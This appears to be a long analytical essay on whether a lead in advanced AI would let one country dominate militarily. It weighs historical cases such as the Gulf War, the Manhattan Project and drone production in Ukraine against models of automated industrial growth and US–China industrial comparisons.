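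Predicted materials also still have to be made. In 2023 the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, tried to make 58 predicted compounds and reported succeeding with 41 in 17 days of continuous work. Josh Leeman and colleagues re-examined the results in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. About two-thirds of the claimed successes, they found, were probably known compounds whose atoms were arranged less regularly than predicted. The robots worked fast, but the weak step was identifying what they had made, much as with the software flaws.

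AI Engineer's *autoresearch and automated experimentation* traces robotic laboratories back to Adam, a 2009 system that formed and tested hypotheses about yeast, and to a mobile robot that searched for better chemical mixtures at the University of Liverpool in 2020. The Liverpool robot ran 688 experiments in eight days and found a mixture about six times as active as the one it started from.

Later systems could run far more tests at once. In early 2026 OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory belonging to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks and asked it to make a protein more cheaply. The system tried more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds, an average of about 6,000 per round, and cut the cost by 40 percent. Thousands of mixtures can be tested side by side because each is a drop of liquid in a plastic tray, but nobody can test submarines in such numbers.

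Drug development gives the clearest comparison between the time AI saves in design and the time testing takes. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis and to design a molecule, rentosertib, that acts on it. The company says this took about 18 months, rather than the usual several years. It had its candidate by early 2021, but the results of a mid-stage trial with 71 patients appeared more than four years later, in 2025, and a large final trial still lay ahead. After 12 weeks, patients on the most effective dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more than at the start, while those on a placebo had lost 20. The drug looks promising, but faster design would not have shortened the 12 weeks of treatment needed to test it.

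Good drug design could save more time if it reduced the number of failures. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Madura Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) found that 80 to 90 percent of these drugs succeeded in first-stage trials, which mainly test safety. That is well above the usual rate. In second-stage trials, which begin to test whether a drug works, only about 40 percent succeeded, which is close to the usual rate, though the count included few drugs. So far, AI seems to have improved the safety of drug candidates more than their effectiveness.

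Some machines are quicker to test than drugs. NASA has used AI to design brackets and mounts for scientific instruments, and the engineer in charge said in 2023 that the software needs only an hour or two to produce a design and that a prototype can be ready within a week. In June 2024 the Dubai company LEAP 71 test-fired a small 3D-printed rocket engine, which worked on the first attempt. The company's software had taken the engine from final specification to manufacture in under two weeks. That software follows rules that engineers wrote rather than learning from data, but the example shows that hardware can be developed quickly if a printer can make the part and failures are inexpensive.

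Google reported in 2021 that its AI could arrange the parts of a chip in under six hours, a task that took engineers months. Other researchers disputed how well it compared with existing tools, but Google used the AI's layouts in real chips. A factory still needs roughly three months to make a batch of advanced chips, so a layout mistake found in the finished chips delays the project by at least that long.

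The best public record of AI in a combat aircraft comes from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, whose AI pilots flew a modified F-16 against a crewed one in 2023. Between December 2022 and September 2023, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, or about one flight every two weeks. AI that writes code faster could have prepared better software for each flight, and better simulators might have made some flights unnecessary, but the record includes no estimate of how many.

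Large weapons take even longer to build or modify. Generous and colleagues report that building the first Columbia-class submarine will take 11 years, from 2020 to 2031, and that even modest changes to existing nuclear warheads typically take a decade. As of November 2025, they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, though they add that a country that had made one would keep it secret. They are more worried about problems where a machine can check an answer cheaply. They estimate that an AI could generate and test a thousand ideas for factoring large numbers in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars, so it would be worth running even if each idea had only a tiny chance of success. They include the design of shaped charges, which focus an explosion to pierce armour, among these problems. A simulation can test a shaped charge cheaply, but an army will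 still want to fire some at real armour.

### Expert forecasts

Nobody can measure the effect of future systems, so forecasters have to extrapolate. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose combined estimate was a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would then become over ten times faster within five years, which is the pace Aschenbrenner assumes. But the respondents were experts on AI, and the speed of technological progress depends just as much on factories, test ranges and clinical trials.

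In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a newer panel when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of prediction) said 2047.

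Both dates may already be too late, because the panel answered before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's report on Anthropic. Mowshowitz notes that even the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted that AI progress would speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, whereas METR estimated about twofold. But reaching this milestone earlier would bring forward only the intellectual work, because the panel's question leaves out the people who build prototypes, run wind tunnels and take new equipment to sea.

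## What past technological leads achieved in war

Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence is the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait. He puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. Whether the war is a good guide to what a lead in superintelligence would achieve depends on why Iraq lost so badly.

### The Gulf War

Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and months to prepare its defences. It placed 26 divisions of conscript infantry in a defensive belt at the front, nine mechanised divisions of better quality behind them, and eight divisions of the elite Republican Guard further back. The coalition, with 795,000 troops, bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before starting a ground war on 24 February 1991 that lasted a hundred hours.

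*Conduct of the Persian Gulf War* (1992), the Department of Defense's report to Congress, estimates that Iraq lost 3,800 tanks, compared with 15 American tanks lost in combat. The coalition lost 240 soldiers, or fewer than one in 3,000. That was less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967, another one-sided victory. The best published prewar forecast of coalition losses was three times too high.

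The department gave much of the credit to new technology, including guided bombs, stealth aircraft, satellite navigation and thermal sights, which detect heat and let tank crews see through darkness and dust. Aschenbrenner gives a similar list.

In *Victory Misunderstood*, Stephen Biddle (1996) argued that these weapons worked so well only because the Iraqis made basic mistakes. His main example is the Battle of 73 Easting, fought in a sandstorm on 26 February. An American troop of 9 tanks and 12 lighter armoured vehicles ran into a Republican Guard position and hit 69 armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. By the end of the battle, the Americans had destroyed 113 and lost one to Iraqi fire.

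The Guard fought back and even counterattacked, so poor morale can't explain this result. Better tanks alone can't explain it either. The US Marines attacked mainly with 1960s tanks that had no thermal sights, and lost fewer tanks than the army did. At the army's training centre in California, units with the newest tanks nearly always lost mock battles to a resident force that simulated Soviet-made tanks like Iraq's, though the resident force knew the ground better. Iraqi incompetence isn't a sufficient explanation either, because other outclassed armies, such as Italy's in North Africa in 1941, had inflicted losses at a rate at least ten times higher.

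Biddle concluded that the technology and the mistakes made each other's effects much larger. The Guard had piled sand around its tanks instead of digging them into the ground, and the piles showed the Americans where to aim without stopping their shells. Iraqi lookouts also failed to warn the main force. Weeks of bombing had taught crews to shelter away from their tanks, so many tanks were probably empty when the attack began. Researchers refought the battle in a computer simulation to see how much each factor mattered:

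| American advantages | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal sights and control of the air | Exposed tanks and no warning | 2 |
| Thermal sights and control of the air | No warning | 5 |
| Thermal sights and control of the air | Exposed tanks | About 2 |
| Thermal sights and control of the air | Neither | Almost 50 |
| Control of the air only | Exposed tanks and no warning | 16 |
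| Control of the air only | Exposed tanks | 39 |
| Neither | Exposed tanks and no warning | 40 |

When the Iraqis made neither mistake in the simulation, the Americans lost more than 70 percent of their vehicles despite all their technology. American skill mattered too. When the American attackers arrived strung out, as a badly trained unit might, they lost more than 25 vehicles even with every other advantage. The exact numbers are not very reliable, since they come from a model of one small battle, but the pattern fits what happened to the Marines and at the training centre.

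### What it implies for a war between peers

If Aschenbrenner is right about 1991, a great power that fell 20 or 30 years behind would collapse as Iraq did. If Biddle is right, a country with such a lead would crush a badly trained army but take heavy losses fighting a well-trained one. Biddle's account fits the evidence better because it explains both the Marines' success with old tanks and the failures of new tanks in California.

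But Biddle's findings don't rule out a decisive advantage from a much larger lead. In the simulations, better technology left the defenders less room for error. The Iraqis could survive the mistake of exposing their tanks only when the Americans had no thermal sights. A large enough lead might leave no room for error at all. An army of 1914 could not have shot down a modern bomber, however well it dug in. There are few historical tests of gaps that wide. In *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), the defence analyst Paul Scharre cites another study by Biddle, which found that the two sides in land wars between 1956 and 1992 were on average less than three years apart in technology.

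AI could also supply some of the skill. If it can aim guns, direct artillery and coordinate an attack, the leading country might gain better soldiers along with better weapons. But its rival would benefit too, because even somewhat older AI might be enough to prevent the mistakes that ruined the Republican Guard. Sounding the alarm when lookouts stop reporting, for example, is a simple task.

The Department of Defense warned against expecting the Gulf War's result elsewhere. The coalition had months to assemble its forces, nobody interfered with its satellites, and the desert left Iraqi vehicles exposed. Despite a technological lead of 20 to 30 years and nearly complete control of the air, the coalition did worst at the tasks most like disarming a nuclear power. The department called finding and destroying Iraq's mobile missile launchers "difficult and costly", and Scharre writes that American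 Patriot batteries were almost entirely ineffective against the missiles Iraq fired at Israel.

### The Manhattan Project

The American lead over Iraq came from decades of investment, but the atomic bomb shows that new physics can become a weapon much faster. Chemists in Berlin split uranium atoms in December 1938. The US Army took charge of building a bomb in mid-1942, and the laboratory that designed it opened at Los Alamos, New Mexico, in the spring of 1943. Its scientists tested a bomb on 16 July 1945. The United States bombed Hiroshima three weeks later, about six and a half years after the discovery and three years after the army took over.

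Most of the Manhattan Project's effort was industrial. A bomb needs fissile material, usually uranium-235 or plutonium, whose atoms can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium and is very hard to separate out, while plutonium has to be made in a reactor. The project cost $1.89 billion through 1945, according to the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson. The uranium plants and other facilities at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, took 63 percent of this, and the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, took 21 percent. Los Alamos, where the bombs were designed, took 4 percent, and other research and development took another 4 percent. Eliminating the cost of all that design and research would have saved less than a tenth of the total.

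Faster designers would hardly have brought the uranium bomb forward, because its design was ready before Oak Ridge had separated enough uranium. The design was so simple that Los Alamos did not test a complete bomb before Hiroshima. The plutonium bomb was harder to design. In 1944, measurements of the first reactor-made samples showed that plutonium would not work in the simple design, and scientists spent another year developing a bomb that used explosives to squeeze a plutonium core. Better thinking might have shortened that year, but Hanford delivered its first plutonium only in February 1945.

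Better thinking might also have made the factories smaller. Oak Ridge's largest plant enriched uranium by pushing it as a gas through porous barriers. The project had considered spinning the gas in centrifuges but abandoned the idea. Modern centrifuges use about a fiftieth as much electricity for the same amount of enrichment. A superintelligence might have chosen centrifuges from the start, but workers would still have had to make thousands of them to a very high standard.

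The Manhattan Project's managers saved time by building in parallel. They paid for three ways of separating uranium, and for plutonium production, before they knew which would work. They also planned for unexpected problems. Hanford's first reactor shut down soon after it started because xenon, a by-product, absorbed the neutrons that kept the reaction going. DuPont had insisted on spare fuel channels, so engineers could solve the problem by adding fuel rather than building a new reactor.

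### The nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The atomic bomb is the closest thing in history to a wonder weapon. The United States was the only country with the bomb from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, but it did not use those four years to dominate the world.

The American nuclear monopoly gave the United States limited military power at first, partly because it had few bombs and little means of delivering them. According to the historian David Alan Rosenberg, the stockpile contained nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948, all of them unassembled. It took 39 men more than two days to put one together. Through 1948 the air force had only about 30 bombers that could carry them, all based in New Mexico. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected the attack to reduce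 Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but not to force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

Political restraint was the other reason. The United States had cut its armed forces by about 85 percent by 1947 (Lin 2026, *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*). When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, President Truman supplied the city by air instead of breaking the blockade by force. Some Americans called for a preventive war, but no administration adopted the idea.

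These two reasons overlap, because the small arsenal was partly a choice. A government bent on conquest would have kept its scientists and factories working at their wartime pace. But by 1955 the United States had more than 2,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had about 200, so a shortage of bombs can't explain why the United States didn't attack then. American leaders had political and moral reasons not to start a war, and they also feared what the Soviet Union could still do to Western Europe and, increasingly, to American cities.

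The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 but not a decisive strategic advantage, so the monopoly is weak evidence that a country with such an advantage would decline to use it. It is better evidence that a country with superintelligence would have to not only invent new weapons but also build them in quantity, and be willing to use them, before its rival caught up.

A rival may catch up sooner than expected. In 1948 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, having closely copied the Nagasaki design with help from spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs.

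### How long weapons programmes take

The US navy developed Polaris, the first American missile for launch from a submerged submarine, quickly in peacetime. The programme began in late 1956, and the first submarine armed with the missiles went on patrol in November 1960. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the navy brought its target date forward by accepting a shorter range for the first missiles. It also cut apart an attack submarine already under construction and inserted a missile section, instead of starting a new hull. Several early test missiles still failed, and engineers had to find out why before they could fix them.

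Major American programmes now take about three times as long. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviews the Pentagon's costliest programmes each year. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that the average time to deliver a capability has risen to more than 12 years. GAO expects it to rise further, because some programmes have postponed important steps without changing their delivery dates. The average covers large, expensive weapons, so it is weak evidence of how long small drones or software take.

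Many of the delays in adopting military technology are institutional rather than physical. Steckler (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, lists eight obstacles to military use of AI, with autonomous drones as the main example. Four of them are cultural inertia, bureaucracy, politics and oversight. Scharre gives the older example of Britain, which developed aircraft carriers first but fell behind Japan and the United States before the Second World War, partly because it had put the air force rather than the navy in charge of naval aviation.

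Urgency can remove much of this kind of delay. For years the Pentagon bought too few armoured vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. Scharre writes that the military fielded 10,000 of them in about a year and a half after Robert Gates, the defence secretary, made them a priority in 2007. Manufacturers already knew how to build such vehicles, though, so the case doesn't show how quickly engineers can invent a new weapon.

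Programmes run late because of immature technology as well as bureaucracy. In 2018 the Pentagon began using a faster process that is supposed to deliver prototypes or equipment within five years. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 depended on technology that wasn't ready. Simplifying the paperwork doesn't solve these engineering problems, although good AI might help engineers solve them.

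The railgun, which fires projectiles with magnetic fields instead of explosives, ran into this kind of trouble. The US Navy spent about $500 million on it over 15 years and cancelled it in 2021. Lin reports that heat wore out the barrel too quickly and that the gun needed more electricity than ships could easily supply. AI might have found a better barrel material, or shown sooner that the project was hopeless. The airborne laser was supposed to shoot down missiles soon after launch, but large, vulnerable aircraft would have had to circle inside enemy airspace to do this. Better analysis could have exposed that flaw before anyone built a prototype.

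Physical delays are harder to remove. Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer, argues for the Modern War Institute that laboratories, test ranges, factories and combat data will become the bottlenecks once intelligence is plentiful. His example is the P-51 Mustang, a Second World War fighter that performed poorly at high altitude until engineers gave it a Merlin engine. Although the engine already existed and the British and American governments badly wanted the aircraft, about 14 months passed between the first flight of a Merlin Mustang in October 1942 and the new model's first combat mission.

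These cases suggest that the 12-year average is mostly not due to physical limits. Determined governments with human engineers have developed major new weapons in three or four years, and modified existing ones in less. AI could shorten this further, but the Manhattan Project and Polaris had already used the most obvious ways to save time, such as building in parallel and accepting lower performance. Much of the remaining time went to construction, production and testing.

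### Copying and countering in Ukraine and Iran

The war in Ukraine shows how quickly an enemy can react to a new weapon. Early in Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine used cheap drones to attack Russian positions. By the end of 2022, Russia was jamming the radio links between drones and their pilots. Many Ukrainian drones can now steer themselves over the last few hundred metres if they lose contact. Others navigate without satellite signals by comparing what their cameras see with stored satellite images. Both sides also protect their positions with simple netting.

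Designs also spread between countries. Russia has built tens of thousands of drones based on Iranian models. The Australian Naval Institute's *The military learning deficit in the West* describes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as sharing battlefield lessons, so that all four can learn from one country's war.

Rheinmetall's chief executive, Armin Papperger, dismissed Ukraine's drone innovations in March 2026, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that some Western militaries shared his view. Carnegie argues that drones will also matter in wars between more sophisticated forces, citing the trouble Iran's drones had just caused the United States and its Gulf partners.

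That conflict lasted 39 days, from 28 February to 8 April. Scharre reports that the United States carried out more than 13,000 strikes and dominated the skies. Iran still launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones, destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft, and killed seven American service members. When he wrote in June, the Iranian government remained in power and still had a stranglehold on the Strait of Hormuz, a vital oil route. The United States had also used about half of its Patriot missiles, and replacing them will take years.

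To achieve this, Iran needed weapons that were cheap, numerous and good enough to get through sometimes. It did not have to match American technology. But the war is only a limited test of Aschenbrenner's claim, because the United States did not occupy Iran and had far less than a century's lead in weapons.

Scharre expects AI to spread just as quickly. He puts Chinese models only a few months behind American ones, partly because Chinese companies train their own on the American models' answers. A government could prevent such training by keeping its best system secret, although spies might still steal the system, as Soviet spies stole the design of the atomic bomb.

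### Whether rivals would have time to adapt

The political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that even a perfect intelligence would win fewer easy victories than people expect, because opponents in war learn to be unpredictable and no plan is sure to succeed. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on a gamble, since the Allies could have cut off the German advance if they had understood it sooner. AI might pick the best gamble available, but that gamble could still fail. An AI that found the way through a well-prepared defence with the fewest losses would still suffer those losses.

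Weisiger expects the limits on past technological leads to apply to new weapons too. Any system that gives one side a large advantage becomes the enemy's main target, and the enemy learns to jam it, hide from it or destroy it. The side with better AI would have to keep replacing what it lost, so its factories would limit what it could do. It might also win the war without getting what it wanted. Weisiger notes that the United States did not lack military power in Afghanistan or Iraq, and that nuclear powers have often struggled against countries with no nuclear weapons. He doubts that even a renewed nuclear monopoly would settle ordinary disputes. This doubt matters less if the aim is to destroy a rival's military power rather than govern its people.

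The best reply is that rivals in the past had time to adapt. Ukraine and Russia have had years of fighting to study each other's weapons. Iraq's army might have learned to dig in its tanks and post better lookouts, but the ground war ended after a hundred hours. A rival would have even less chance to learn from a surprise attack meant to disarm it in a day.

Rapid research could also leave a rival permanently behind. Suppose a country needs nine months to field a defence against a new weapon. If its enemy introduces a new weapon every two years, the country is exposed for nine months out of every 24. If the enemy introduces one every three months, three more will have appeared by the time the first defence is ready, and the country is never fully protected.

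But for this to happen, the leading country has to build new weapons and train people to use them every three months, not just design them. That is plausible for cyberattacks and drone software, which engineers can change without building a new factory. It is much less plausible for submarines, missile defences or anything else that takes years to build. An article in Small Wars Journal answers such doubts by noting that skeptics also raised bottlenecks against Aschenbrenner's forecasts, whose dates have so far held up well. But those dates mostly concern progress in AI, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how fast a country could build a missile defence.

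The rival can also defend itself without inventing anything new. Before a war begins, it can disperse its forces, dig in and keep important computers off outside networks. If it has nuclear weapons, it doesn't have to counter every new weapon, as long as the leading country can't be confident of destroying or stopping all its nuclear weapons.

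## Winning by mass production with known technology

The United States will need years to replace the Patriot missiles it used against Iran, although its engineers already know how to make them. A country that could build such weapons a hundred times faster might not need better ones, because it could field more missiles, drones, satellites and ships than any rival could destroy.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, thinks AI could make this possible without a scientific breakthrough. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) assumes AI that can do the mental work people do, but no superintelligence and no new technology. He still expects an automated economy to outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon. If he is right, slow research would matter much less, because factories would be copying designs that already work.

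### Machines that build machines

Factories can make nearly everything that goes into another factory except the workers. If a country doubled its machines without doubling its workforce, many of the machines would sit idle. According to Binder, this is partly why Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. If robots could do the work, factories could make their own workers, and each new factory could help build the next. Aschenbrenner predicts this kind of industrial explosion.

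In Forethought's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill describe three phases of that transformation. AI first directs human workers, for example by telling an untrained person which part to fit next. Robots then take over the physical work and build more robots and factories. The last phase uses atomically precise manufacturing, which nobody has, so an argument from known technology can use only the first two.

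AI could start directing human workers before good robots exist, but this alone would not keep output doubling. If better instructions made every worker twice as productive, output would double once and then stop growing until something else improved. Repeated doubling requires robots that can replace the workers.

### Estimates of how fast output could double

| Estimate | Basis | Doubling time |
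|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, factories | How long factories take to build | About 2.5 years |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, robots | How soon a robot earns back its price | Under 6 months |
| Binder, everything reinvested | American industrial statistics | About 1 year |
| Binder, half reinvested | The same | 20 months |
| Binder, no fossil fuels | The same | Closer to 2 years than 1 |
| Davidson, soon after AGI | His own estimate | About 1 year |

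In the Forethought paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse note that new power stations and high-tech factories take one to three years to build, so they suppose that automated factories could copy themselves in two years. If three-quarters of the factories make more factories and the rest make other goods, the number of factories grows by 75% every two years and so doubles about every two and a half years.

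The faster estimate is based on the price of robots. A $100,000 robot that works almost around the clock might replace $250,000 of wages a year and cost $25,000 a year to run. It would earn back its price in less than six months, and its owner could then buy another. This shows that investors would want many robots, but not that anyone could build them that fast. The earnings also depend on today's wages, which would fall as robots took over the work.

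Binder's method is better because it accounts for what every industry needs from every other. The US government publishes input-output tables, which record, for example, how much electricity and ore an aluminium smelter buys. Binder used the 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries, along with data on each industry's buildings and equipment. In his model, he replaced workers with robots and computer chips, and used a method devised by John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together.

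A simplified example shows why growth is so fast. Suppose an automated economy has $100 billion worth of mines, power stations and factories. Each year, it can replace whatever wears out and build another $100 billion worth. If it reinvests everything, it doubles in a year. If people consume half of that new output, it grows by 50 percent a year and doubles in about 20 months.

Binder finds that the economy still doubles in well under two years after allowing for construction delays, and that robots and chips could cost ten times as much without slowing growth much. Forecasts based on input-output tables have been accurate before. In 1945 the economist Wassily Leontief used the tables to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points. But he was looking only five years ahead, at an economy that still ran on human labour,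 which is a much smaller step than predicting an economy with no workers.

The first doubling would also be slower, because today's economy has few robots that can work unaided and few of the machine tools needed to make more. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again.

Much faster growth may be possible later. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that fruit flies, which have brains, digestion and limbs, can double their total mass in less than a week. This shows that physics allows complicated machines to copy themselves quickly, but fruit flies are made of soft tissue and eat ready-made food. Nobody knows how to build a steelworks that can double that quickly, so a doubling time of weeks would need new technology.

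### What a lead is worth

If two countries start with industries of the same size, and one begins to grow earlier but both grow at the same rate, then

leader's advantage = 2^(lead time / doubling time)

| Doubling time | 6-month lead | 1-year lead | 2-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 2 years | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 1 year | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
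| 3 months | 4 times | 16 times | 256 times |

At Binder's rate of one doubling a year, a one-year lead gives the leader twice its rival's output. That is a large advantage in a long war, but it is well short of what the coalition had over Iraq in 1991, and countries have often held out against enemies that produced twice as much. A sixteenfold advantage would be much harder to resist, but a one-year lead provides it only if output doubles every three months. In the early years, when electricity takes four years to double, a one-year lead gives the leader only about 20 percent more output than its rival.

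Under these assumptions the ratio never widens. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson considers a case where larger economies grow faster, which can turn a small lead into a huge one. Suppose one country's economy is twice the size of another's, and each grows at a rate proportional to its size, starting at 10 percent a year for the larger and 5 percent for the smaller. The larger economy is three times the size of the smaller after five years and 11 times after nine. The formula makes the larger economy infinite after ten years, so its growth would have to slow before then.

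One objection Davidson raises to his own argument is that countries that trade grow together, so the United States, with about a quarter of the world's output, could not outgrow the other three-quarters if those countries traded with one another. A country or trading bloc would need more than half of world output. He thinks a lead in AI might raise the United States' share above half, since Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. He also notes that the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

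He is most convinced by the objection that rivals can copy what the leader has to invent. At one doubling a year, a two-year lead is a fourfold advantage. If copying cut that lead to six months, the advantage would shrink to 1.4 times. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a determined effort to keep its technology from spreading.

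Making weapons also slows the industrial growth needed to mass-produce them. In the simplified economy above, a country that reinvests all its output for four years ends up with 16 times as much industry, compared with five times as much if it puts half its output into weapons. In theory, the best plan is to build only factories for years and then switch to weapons, but that leaves the country lightly armed while its rivals can see what it is doing.

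Those rivals could put more of their existing economies into weapons. The United States spends about 3 percent of its output on defence, but it spent nearly 40 percent at the height of the Second World War. A rival that made the same change could buy about 13 times as many weapons without any economic growth. A leader's economy would have to double almost four times to provide the same gain. The leader could also shift more of its output to weapons, but its growth would then slow.

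### Drones, robots and wartime production

Ukraine shows how fast production of a simple weapon can grow without automated factories. In December 2023, President Zelensky promised that Ukraine would make a million drones the following year. By July 2026, he put output at 10 million a year and was aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Growing from one million to ten million in about two and a half years means doubling roughly every nine months. A November report from РБК-Україна, *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*, puts 2026 production of small drones that a pilot steers through a camera at 8 to 9 million.

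Figures for other countries are harder to compare. President Putin said Russia made more than 1.5 million drones in 2024. China doesn't publish its military output, but Chinese companies make most of the world's civilian drones and many of the motors, batteries and other parts that both Russia and Ukraine use. The rapid growth in Ukraine's drone production therefore depended partly on factories in China.

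According to РБК-Україна's report, drones in such numbers have changed Russian assaults, which used to involve groups of 30 to 50 people. But most small drones can fly no more than a few tens of kilometres. Ten million of them would do little for the United States in a war with China unless ships or aircraft carried them across the Pacific, and ships and aircraft take much longer to build.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that the world made about 16 million drones of all kinds in 2025, 570,000 robotic arms, and only 16,000 humanoid robots. It also examines how fast output of other goods grew when a war suddenly raised demand.

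| Product | Yearly growth after demand rose | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | 4.65-fold | 5 months |
| American tanks, Second World War | 4.47-fold | 6 months |
| American fighter aircraft, Second World War | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.91-fold | 13 months |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.7-fold | 16 months |

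Output of several of these products grew faster than Binder expects a fully automated economy to grow. Governments achieved this by moving workers, steel and car factories out of civilian production. Such growth ends when there is nothing left to move, whereas an automated economy could in principle keep doubling. But any industrial country can redirect its civilian production this way, including one that has fallen behind in AI.

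Denain and Rivière then imagine that at the end of 2027 robots become good enough to do most manual work. With ordinary human managers, they think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They call 100 to 200 million drones a year achievable and 300 to 500 million ambitious. Ten million robots working around the clock would work as many hours as about 42 million full-time workers, more than three times the number of workers in American factories.

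### What has to grow together

Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* criticizes Aschenbrenner's essays, in which he imagines robot factories building more robot factories until they cover the Nevada desert. The review points out that the factories would need materials, and that any robots used to mine and transport those materials would have to be built from materials too. Producing far more of one advanced product means producing more of every component, and people still have to approve plans and move things. The review cites CERN, the European physics laboratory, which spent $20 million and several years on a plan for its next collider before building anything. It concludes that a robot revolution will take decades at best.

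The review is right about components, but Binder's calculation already accounts for them, since the tables show how much of each component every industry needs. His calculation is weaker on the review's other point, about time. The tables record how much copper a factory uses, for instance, but not how long it takes to get permission for a copper mine. Binder argues that mining makes up only about 1 percent of output, so even large increases in its cost would hardly slow growth. That is a good answer if copper becomes expensive, but if new mines take ten years to open, paying more won't produce enough copper within two years.

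Humanoid robots already have one such bottleneck. Each needs 20 to 40 reducers, the gearboxes that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world's entire supply of precision reducers would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful by comparison. But reducers don't require the extreme precision or clean rooms of chip production, and Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise output 10 to 30 times by 2030. On that estimate, the shortage would delay mass production by a few years, which counts against the review's forecast of decades.

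Electricity would be harder to expand. American industry uses about a quarter of the country's power, so even if it took all the rest from homes and offices, industry could double its supply only twice before it needed new power stations. Advanced chips would be harder still, because no country makes them alone. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third for a while. He thinks a government might accept that for lasting dominance, but it would be a dangerous choice for a country with a lead of only a year.

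The robots also have to be good enough to make weapons quickly. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) discuss the view that military strength depends mainly on having many important weapons, such as drones. If so, they argue, slow progress in robotics is a reason to doubt, at least in the short term, that AI would let a country make weapons fast enough to dominate its rivals.

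Current sales support their doubt. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that factories installed just over 600,000 industrial robots in 2025 and forecasts 806,000 for 2029. At that pace, annual installations would take about nine years to double. Denain and Rivière add that most of today's humanoids can't do much useful work, and that researchers and marketing departments buy many of them.

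Binder replies that poor intelligence limits robots more than poor bodies do. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, and surgeons now operate with them. An AI that could do every job a person can do from a computer could also control such an arm. This argument is persuasive for machines that already work well under human control, and it suggests that slow robot sales today are weak evidence about sales after AGI. But AI may not master every remote job at the same time. It could become superhuman at mathematics and software years before it could reliably fit a wiring harness, and during those years the leading country would still need human workers.

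A few jobs that only people can do would delay the explosion rather than prevent it. Binder argues that if people had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. That assumes the freed workers can do the remaining jobs, but retraining office workers as chip engineers or submarine welders could take years.

### Chinese factories and American chips

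The lead formula assumes that both countries start with industries of the same size, but China's is larger than America's. The leader's real advantage is the formula's result multiplied by the ratio of its starting size to its rival's. If the United States had the lead, it would first have to make up the difference. In 2024 China's manufacturing value added was about 1.6 times America's, its electricity generation about 2.3 times, and its steel output more than 12 times. The International Federation of Robotics reports that China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025 and the United States fewer than 38,500.

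| Measure | China relative to the United States | US lead needed to draw level, doubling yearly | The same, doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing, by value added | 1.6 times | 8 months | 2 months |
| Electricity | 2.3 times | 14 months | 4 months |
| Industrial robots installed | 9.2 times | 38 months | 10 months |
| Steel | 12.6 times | 44 months | 11 months |

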